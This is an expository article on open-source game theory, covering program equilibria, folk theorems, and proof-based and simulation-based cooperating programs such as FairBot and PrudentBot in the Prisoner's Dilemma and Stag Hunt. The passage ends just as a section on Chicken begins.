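# Which games beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma admit good outcomes between agents that can read each other's code

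## Games played by programs that read each other

Game theory uses mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its standard models, players choose at the same time and cannot see how the others decide. In open-source game theory, each player instead delegates the choice to a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before it acts. The programs' actions then determine what each player gets. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the model could describe AI agents, smart contracts and institutions with transparent rules.

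Self-interested players who meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma ordinarily both defect. The field grew out of the finding that programs that read each other can cooperate in this game, with neither player gaining by switching to a different program. In many other conflicts, people bargain over how to split a gain, dare each other to back down, or want to coordinate but don't know on what. How far the result extends to these games depends on what the programs can do and on which outcomes we count as good.

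### Payoffs, equilibria and threats

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which gave the field its central definition, uses the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both share, but each does best by refusing while the other shares, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoff matrix below lists what the two receive in each case, with player 1's payoff first. The numbers come from *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988).

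| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 refuses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other does. In this game it is always to refuse, because refusing gives 3 instead of 2 if the other player shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual refusal, which gives each player 1, while mutual sharing would give each 2. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-efficient) if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual refusal is not efficient. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player gets 3 and the other gets 0, so an efficient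 outcome can still be unfair.

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives each action some probability. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when he or she responds as well as possible. In the disk-space game it is 1. Player 2 does the most damage by refusing, and player 1 then does best to refuse as well. Refusing always gives player 1 at least 1, so no threat could keep player 1 in an arrangement worth less than that.

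### The program game

Call the ordinary game, with its actions and payoffs, the base game. In the program game built on top of it, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then outputs an action in the base game. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two programs, p₁(p₂) for what player 1's program outputs after reading player 2's, and u₁ for player 1's payoff in the base game. Player 1's payoff in the program game is then

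U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

and player 2's has the same form. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(p₁′, p₂) for every program p₁′ that player 1 could submit instead, and likewise for player 2. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The programs must reach a decision for any of this to work, and conditional promises can easily prevent that. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, two programs that each run the other to find out what it will do never finish. Howard dealt with this by setting a time limit. Tennenholtz admits only programs without loops, which always stop, and gives a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a faulty one. Duclaux, Formenti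 and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, fix a set of programs in which every member halts on every other, while Cooper and colleagues require only that the submitted programs halt against each other with probability 1. These choices can affect which outcomes are equilibria, because a program equilibrium only has to withstand deviations to permitted programs.

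The idea is older than its name. Howard borrowed from the game theorist Ken Binmore the idea of players who carry a numerical code of their own program on their foreheads, and he designed a program, MIRROR, that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. In an imaginary tournament with the payoffs above, five copies of MIRROR meet five programs that always defect; each copy of MIRROR earns 13 points and each defector 9. MIRROR has to recognise its own text, but a program cannot contain a full copy of itself plus anything else. Howard therefore wrote the instructions once plainly and once in quotation marks, and the program checks that the other text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. As his paper went to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Cooper and colleagues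 also count part of a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein among the forerunners. In 2004 Tennenholtz added the general definition and a theorem about all games, building on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A folk theorem is a result that every feasible payoff giving each player at least their minimax payoff is reached in some equilibrium. The classic folk theorems concern infinitely repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, point out that a game played once has no later rounds, so players can't threaten this kind of punishment. Readable code makes the threat possible again, because a program can detect a deviation before anyone has acted.

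According to the theorem, two players can receive payoffs (v₁, v₂) in some program equilibrium exactly when (a) some pair of mixed strategies, with each player randomising independently, yields those payoffs, and (b) neither player receives less than their minimax payoff.

To prove that the two conditions suffice, let t₂ be the mixed strategy with which player 2 holds player 1 to the minimax payoff, and t₁ the one with which player 1 does the same to player 2. Both players submit one and the same text:

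> If the other program's text is identical to mine, play my part of (s₁, s₂). Otherwise play my part of (t₁, t₂).

The program's behavior can depend on which player it acts for, so identical copies can still play different strategies. If both players submit this program, the comparison succeeds and they receive v₁ and v₂. If player 1 submits anything else, the comparison fails and player 2's program plays t₂. Player 1 then earns at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than v₁, whatever the new program does. The same holds for player 2, so neither player gains by switching.

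Tennenholtz's written proof stops there, but the converse has a short proof. In any program equilibrium, the payoffs come from two independently randomised outputs, which is condition (a). For (b), player 1 can always submit a constant program, which ignores its input, and have it play a mixed strategy. Player 2's program can read the probabilities but not the result of the draw. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some mixed strategy guarantees player 1 at least the minimax payoff against every reply. If an equilibrium gave player 1 less than that, player 1 would gain by switching to this constant program, so it would not be an equilibrium.

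In the disk-space game, the theorem implies that mutual sharing, which gives each player 2, is a program equilibrium with refusal as the threat. It also implies many other equilibria. Suppose the agreed plan is that player 1 always shares and player 2 shares half the time. Player 1 then averages 1 and player 2 averages 2.5. Because player 1 gets no less than the minimax payoff, this unequal plan is also a program equilibrium, and it is efficient.

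### The old equilibria remain

Reading code adds equilibria to a game without removing any. Suppose the base game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. If each player submits a program that always plays their action from that equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other program's action stays the same and their original action was already a best reply to it. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for programs that can read all of each other's code, only learn part of what the other program is, or learn nothing about it. The reasoning also covers mixed equilibria, as long as the programs can randomise.

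Mutual refusal therefore remains an equilibrium of the disk-space game no matter how transparent the programs are. The equilibrium is weak, since a player who replaces "always refuse" with Howard's MIRROR loses nothing against a constant refuser and would gain if the other player made the same change. But it is still an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone.

### Randomness that both programs can see

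Condition (a) requires the players to randomise independently. This does little harm in the disk-space game, but in games where the players need to coordinate, it can rule out the outcome they most want. Suppose two firms each adopt technical standard A or B. They profit only if they match, and each has a favourite.

| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
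| **Firm 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The firms could fairly toss a coin that both can see, adopting A on heads and B on tails. Each firm then averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Without the common coin, let firm 1 adopt A with probability p and firm 2 with probability q. Their expected payoffs are 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only if pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), that is, p + q = 1, and both firms then get 4p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where each firm gets only 1 because they choose differently half the time. If one firm instead gave in to the other's favourite, it would also get 1, and the other would get 3. Compared with that, equal treatment by independent mixing leaves one firm 2 worse off and the other no better off.

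The payoffs (2, 2) are feasible with shared randomness but not without it. Shared randomness makes every weighted average of the payoff pairs in the matrix feasible, while players who randomize independently can reach only some of these averages. Tennenholtz noted this gap and left mixtures of programs to later work.

Kalai and colleagues closed it without assuming an outside coin. They describe a contract for a game much like this one. In a version for the two firms, each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, along with the contract, which says that they adopt A if the numbers match and B if they differ. If a firm picks its number at random, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other firm picks. When both do this, neither can tilt the result, and each averages 2. The numbers must stay hidden until both are submitted, which can be done with cryptography. Each firm openly submits a large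 integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and nobody else can practically tell which until the firm reveals the factors.

The commitment folk theorem shows that every finite two-player game has a single collection of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every payoff pair that is feasible with shared randomness and gives each player at least the minimax payoff. A device has three parts: a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans agree, the rules add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remainder as the random draw that selects an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions, which each has drawn in advance from the mixed strategy that punishes the other. A player cannot change the odds of any outcome by tampering with their number, because the other number is uniformly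 random, and naming a different plan triggers the punishment. Commitment is voluntary, so either player can choose to play the base game as it stands.

This result goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem, even though his programs can randomise and these devices cannot. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to Tennenholtz considering only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, whereas in theirs the players randomise over which device to submit. The collection excludes any device that reads the other's fallback action before responding, because such a device could avoid the punishment.

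Shared randomness and readable code do different jobs, and the example of the two firms needs only shared randomness. Either result of the coin flip leads to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so neither firm has a reason to deviate and no program needs to enforce the result. Kalai and colleagues give another example in which both are needed. Two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each; if only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0; if both relinquish, they get 0. Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so a player assigned to relinquish by a coin flip would fight anyway. Code that punishes disobedience also achieves little without a shared coin. If each player independently relinquishes with probability r, each averages (1 − r)(2 + 8r), which peaks at 3⅛ when r is ⅜. If a shared coin determines who fights, and each program threatens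 to fight if the other player disobeys, each player averages 5.

Cooper and colleagues instead make the shared randomness part of the rules by letting all the programs read the same stream of random numbers. They too obtain a folk theorem for payoffs feasible with correlation, provided each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff.

### Four tests

An outcome is attainable if some program equilibrium produces it. With shared randomness, every finite two-player game has an efficient attainable outcome. The base game has at least one Nash equilibrium, which gives each player at least the minimax payoff. If that equilibrium is inefficient, some mixture of outcomes makes one player better off and neither worse off. The best such mixture is efficient and still gives each player at least the minimax payoff, so it is attainable. Since this holds for every such game, distinguishing between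 games requires further criteria: whether the outcome is robust, whether independently written programs would select it, and how strong an incentive each player has to commit to a demand.

Cooperation is robust if it survives the other side's program being written differently. Howard already saw that adding a few spaces to one line produces a program that recognises its own copies but defects against the original. Cooper and colleagues call equilibria that rely on matching source code "extremely fragile". Programs cannot in general compare behaviour instead of text, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable, as van der Hoek and colleagues note. More modest repairs exist. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Another repair is to use ε-grounded programs,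 which simulate the other program but with a small probability ε act without doing so.

Choosing among equilibria is a separate difficulty. Suppose firm 1 submits a text-matching program that aims at A, and firm 2 submits one that aims at B. Each program belongs to a program equilibrium, but their texts differ, so both punish. Firm 1's program adopts A with probability ¾, firm 2's adopts A with probability ¼, and each firm's average payoff is ¾. Either firm would have done better to accept the other's choice and receive 1. Kalai and colleagues concede that their equilibria require a great deal of coordination because there are so many of them. They compare the firms to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two will probably manage this if they can talk beforehand, but strangers writing programs may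 not have talked.

The commitment incentive is what a player gains by submitting a program that makes an unconditional demand when the other player's program gives way. Suppose firm 2's program reads firm 1's and adopts whichever standard firm 1's program will adopt. Firm 1 then does best with a program that always adopts A, which earns it 3 instead of the 2 it would get from the coin. In the equilibria of the folk theorem this demand fails, because the programs' texts don't match and firm 2's program punishes firm 1. But the proof assumes that the punishing program has already been submitted, and shows only that the other player would not gain by deviating. Against a firm that always adopts A, firm 2's punishing program adopts A a quarter of the time and earns ¼, while a program that always adopted A would earn 1. If firm 2 expects an unconditional demand, it therefore has good reason not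 to submit the punishing program on which the folk theorem relies.

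## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In some games, both players prefer the same outcome among those that treat them alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and both prefer the stag. Programmers facing such a game have little to bargain over. Their problem is to write programs that reach this outcome even when neither programmer has seen the other's work. Most designs in open-source game theory come from attempts to solve this problem for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

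The payoffs below are the ones Duclaux and colleagues use. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in the disk-space game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The minimax payoff is 0.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

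In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the text-matching program from the folk theorem cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Like Howard's MIRROR, CliqueBot fails when two programmers word the same rule differently. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but would have to know those texts in advance and check that each would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues object that all the reasoning then happens outside the program.

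Looser textual cues are worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner included the words these programs looked for but defected anyway.

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It can search for a proof of what the other program will do, which avoids the endless loop that occurs when two programs run each other.

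### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since a number can encode a program or a proof, a statement about what a program does can be turned into a statement about numbers, and Peano Arithmetic can prove many of these. Write X(Y) = C for "program X cooperates when it reads program Y", and □φ for "Peano Arithmetic proves φ". FairBot (FB) is the program that satisfies

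FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with it. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

It is hard to guess what happens when FairBot meets itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all answered a version of this question wrongly at first, as he had himself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, later put it to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection after five minutes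 of discussion. The usual argument for defection is that FairBot would have to prove that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on without end.

The argument is wrong because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

> If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves this formula only when it can also prove φ itself, so it cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true.

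The standard proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then φ" (in symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ)). Its construction resembles the way Howard's program quotes its own text. The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the equivalent statement □Ψ → φ has one too.
2. Peano Arithmetic can verify any given proof, so □Ψ also has a proof.
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of φ. Hence □Ψ → □φ.
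4. We assumed that □φ → φ, so □Ψ → φ.
5. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so we have just proved Ψ. That makes □Ψ provable, and with step 4 it gives φ.

Now take two FairBots, possibly with different texts. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The definition of FairBot gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so

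□(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).

This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so Peano Arithmetic proves A ∧ B. Both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that provably cooperates with FairBot still earns 2. FairBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches to one earns 0 or −1.

The proof doesn't require the programs' source code to match, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots don't need the same axioms either, provided both systems can prove a shared core of arithmetic. For example, a FairBot that adds the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" will cooperate with one that adds the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent".

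### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a real defect. Plenty of things in the world behave like CooperateBot without having any claim to be repaid; their half-joking example is a cold virus that "refrains" from making its host sicker. They therefore propose PrudentBot (PB):

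PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □[¬□⊥ → X(DB) = D].

Here DB is DefectBot, the program that always defects, and ⊥ is a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The first condition is FairBot's. The second requires a proof that, if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the other program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, while FairBot and PrudentBot meet it.

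FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action is determined by a formula of provability logic that may refer only to what Peano Arithmetic can prove about how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards simpler modal agents. A modal agent therefore treats two opponents the same if they provably always act alike, even if their code is different. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats a reworded copy of itself differently from an exact one.

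PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with any modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, so an agent that looks only at how its opponent treats it cannot tell the two apart. Barasz and colleagues prove that such an agent must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot.

### Working out a match world by world

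Two members of the team that designed PrudentBot wrote a computer program that works out what two modal agents do. The method uses a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every lower-numbered world. Logical connectives work as usual within each world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. One can think of world 0 as an imaginary case in which Peano Arithmetic proves everything.

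One can work out a match by filling in the programs' actions from world 0 upwards until they stop changing. The action that persists is the one the program really takes. A statement about the match is provable in Peano Arithmetic exactly when it is true in every world.

| Whose action | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot, against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
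| **FairBot, against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot, against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot, against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate in world 0 because □ statements are automatically true there. In world 1, each copy cooperates because the other cooperated in world 0, and by the same reasoning both cooperate in every higher world.

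Against DefectBot, FairBot again cooperates in world 0. It defects from world 1 on, because DefectBot did not cooperate in world 0. So FairBot does in fact defect against DefectBot, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this because the statement is false in world 0. This is why PrudentBot's second test includes the clause "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent". That clause, ¬□⊥, is false in world 0 and true everywhere else, so "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" is true in every world. FairBot therefore passes the test, and PrudentBot behaves towards it as another FairBot would. Without the clause, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot from world 1 on, and FairBot would defect in return from world 2.

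CooperateBot always passes PrudentBot's first test. In the second test, the conditional statement holds in world 0 but fails in world 1, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. This failure makes PrudentBot defect from world 2 onward.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above cannot be run as a program. No procedure decides whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, so its search might never end. Critch's version searches only through proofs of up to k characters. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

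With k = 10, DupocBot always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that its opponent cooperates. For large k, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the proof system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some threshold, then it also proves p(k) for all k above some possibly higher threshold. Take p(k) to be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy when both have limit k". By the definition of DupocBot, a proof of this statement in at most k characters would make it true, so the theorem applies and the two programs cooperate. The self-referring sentence Ψ replaces the endless regress with a single argument whose length grows much more slowly than k.

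The two programs don't have to be copies. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, as long as their limits are high enough and leave extra room for longer opponents. But DupocBot must be able to verify the other program's cooperation, so it defects against code that is too tangled to verify, even if that code would have cooperated. The time needed to search every possible text also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programmers can tell the program which proofs to try first, and that two DupocBots given the right proof at the start would finish almost at once.

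CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It never takes advantage of a cooperator, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other, even though their rule seems more generous than DupocBot's. The proof is the same as for DupocBot, except that p(k) is the statement that CupodBot defects against its copy.

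The chain of worlds makes this easier to see, if we ignore the length limit. In world 0 every proof search succeeds, so each program takes whichever action it requires a proof for. FairBot starts with cooperation and the unlimited CupodBot starts with defection, and each copy then keeps taking that action because the other does. Critch and colleagues conclude from this that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's.

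### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

The ε-grounded programs mentioned earlier make simulation workable. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes one now called the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each step ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain finishes with probability 1 and takes 1/ε program runs on average, or 10 if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each of the others copies the program it ran, so both players cooperate for certain. The paper compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The paper also turns strategies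 for other repeated two-player games into programs for games played once.

If ε is too large, defecting becomes profitable. Suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1 submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Since player 1 gains 3 when player 2 cooperates and pays 1 to cooperate, player 1's average payoff is

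3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

At q = 1 this is 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. At q = 0 it is 3ε. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating exactly when 3ε ≤ 2, so ε can be at most 2/3. Programmers would want it much lower, because the program can still be exploited. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and loses ε on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

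### When different designs meet

Two programmers who abandon CliqueBot may choose different replacements. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) checks whether four replacements are compatible in the Prisoner's Dilemma: the proof-based FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these, but with one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair of the four cooperates and forms a program equilibrium.

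The proof for the two FairBots is short. Let F be the proof-based one and G the ε-grounded one. If Peano Arithmetic proves that G cooperates with F, then F cooperates with G, by F's definition. If F cooperates with G, then G cooperates with F, because G either cooperates outright or copies F. Together these give

□[G(F) = C] → G(F) = C,

and by Löb's theorem G(F) = C is provable. F finds the proof, and both cooperate. It doesn't matter that one program reasons and the other simulates.

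The original PrudentBot would defect against the ε-grounded FairBot because the latter occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore adjusts PrudentBot to require a proof only that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

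These results don't account for limits on proof length, which matter for PrudentBot. To pass PrudentBot's second test, an opponent that searches for proofs must provably fail to find a proof about DefectBot, and the proof that its search fails may be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether two length-limited PrudentBots cooperate depends on an unsolved question in logic about how long such proofs must be. If the proofs must exceed the limit, the two defect against each other. DupocBot does not have this problem when it plays against itself.

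Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness, which Oesterheld tells Filan is still an intuitive idea. It isn't obvious, for instance, how a program should respond to another that cooperates 95% of the time. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates slightly more than 95% of the time in return, while a FairBot that requires proof of certain cooperation always defects against it. Critch and colleagues suggest a compromise program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with at least that probability. For large k and q of at least ½, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

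No program can do well against every opponent, either, because for any program X, someone could write another that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues see this as an obstacle to defining a best program, but they don't expect such opponents to arise naturally.

### Which programs survive

These proofs don't work for DupocBot against CupodBot. Each program looks for evidence of a different action, so there is no obvious self-fulfilling prediction. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but left the question open. The two programs are mirror images, but this doesn't prove that they take opposite actions, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system the programs use.

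Duclaux and colleagues solved this in 2026 by building a proof system in which swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot and CupodBot must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1, whatever the length limit. The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

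They then let eight programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Four are DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The others run the opponent against fixed test programs:

- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent does to CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
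- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

If players may randomize among the eight programs, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate and earn 2 each. In another, both always defect and earn 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. They both cooperate with probability 11/18 and earn 1.5 each on average.

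DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. To see why, suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability s and DupocBot otherwise. DefectBot earns 3s against this mixture, so it does better than cooperating if s exceeds 2/3. TitForTatBot can replace DupocBot some of the time, since it also defects against DefectBot, but OBot exploits it. TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while OBot defects against TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. Only DupocBot stops both DefectBot and OBot from profiting.

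The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and every one evolved to full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000, alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 of them.

This is encouraging evidence about selection, but the result depends somewhat on which programs take part. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everything except DupocBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. With the original eight programs, the share was 95.9% under the opposite assumption about the unsolved question of proof length, which affects two of DupocBot's matches. Most of the populations that failed were stuck at mutual defection, where a few DupocBots spread very slowly because they meet almost nobody who will cooperate.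 The simulation shows that cooperative programs spread when successful designs get copied, but two strangers who each submit one program and play once have no such history to learn from.

### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
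|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the Stag Hunt, neither player gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag, so both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. It is also the only efficient outcome. Both hunting hare is another equilibrium, and a safer one. A player who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so stag is better only if p is more than ¾. Players who can't read each other's code may therefore both hunt hare because each doubts the other will hunt stag.

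Programs that read each other can remove the doubt. The designs above don't refer to payoffs, so every match has the same outcome if we replace "cooperate" with "stag" and "defect" with "hare". FairBot hunts stag exactly when it can prove that the other program will, and two FairBots both hunt stag. Each player then gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, so neither could gain by switching.

FairBot is also a safe choice. It never hunts stag alone, so it earns at least 3 against every opponent and 4 against those it can prove will join it. A program that always hunts hare earns exactly 3, so submitting FairBot is never worse and sometimes better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, FairBot can do worse than always defecting, because DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and FairBot earns only 2. Always hunting hare remains an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but a player who can submit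 FairBot has no good reason to choose it.

A small change in the rule can still lead to a worse outcome. In this game, CupodBot's rule becomes "hunt stag unless I can prove that you will hunt hare". Two copies of CupodBot prove that they will both hunt hare, and do so, even though the rule sounds trusting. They get 3 each, when both could have had 4. This pair is not a program equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by switching to a program that always hunts stag. The remaining CupodBot would find no proof of hare and would also hunt stag. The bad outcome therefore comes from the choice of programs, and a programmer who understood them would avoid it.

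When DupocBot, a length-limited FairBot, meets CupodBot, DupocBot hunts hare while CupodBot hunts stag alone. This mismatch gave DupocBot its best possible payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, so both do worse than if they had hunted stag together.

PrudentBot's extra caution also hurts it in the Stag Hunt. Against a program that always hunts stag, it hunts hare, because its opponent would hunt stag even with a program that always hunts hare. Refusing to cooperate with such an opponent raises PrudentBot's payoff from 2 to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt it lowers PrudentBot's payoff from 4 to 3 and leaves the other player with nothing. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem. It reaches stag with itself for any positive ε, and the upper limit of 2/3 on ε no longer applies because no deviation can earn more than 4.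 A small ε is still sensible, since FairBot loses 3ε on average against a program that always hunts hare.

### Punishment that costs nothing

Both games are favourable because the action FairBot plays when it finds no proof of cooperation both punishes a defector and is the best response to one. Defecting against DefectBot earns 0 instead of −1, and hunting hare against a program that always hunts hare earns 3 instead of 0. A player who knew that the other would submit an unconditional defector would still be happy to submit FairBot. This was not true for the firms choosing a standard, because punishing a stubborn rival earned them less than giving way.

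This removes the incentive to commit to defection. A player who submits DefectBot against FairBot gets 0 instead of 2, and one who submits a program that always hunts hare gets 3 instead of 4. If a player submits a program that always hunts stag, FairBot can prove what it will do and hunts stag too, but FairBot's player wants that outcome anyway.

FairBot can make a harmful mistake only when the other program would have cooperated and FairBot cannot prove it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even this mistake does not hurt FairBot's own player, who gets a payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, it lowers the payoff of FairBot's player by 1 and the other player's by 4. Players therefore have more reason in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma to write code that others can easily check.

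## Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each decides whether to swerve or to dare the other by driving straight. A driver who dares while the other swerves wins. If both dare, they crash.

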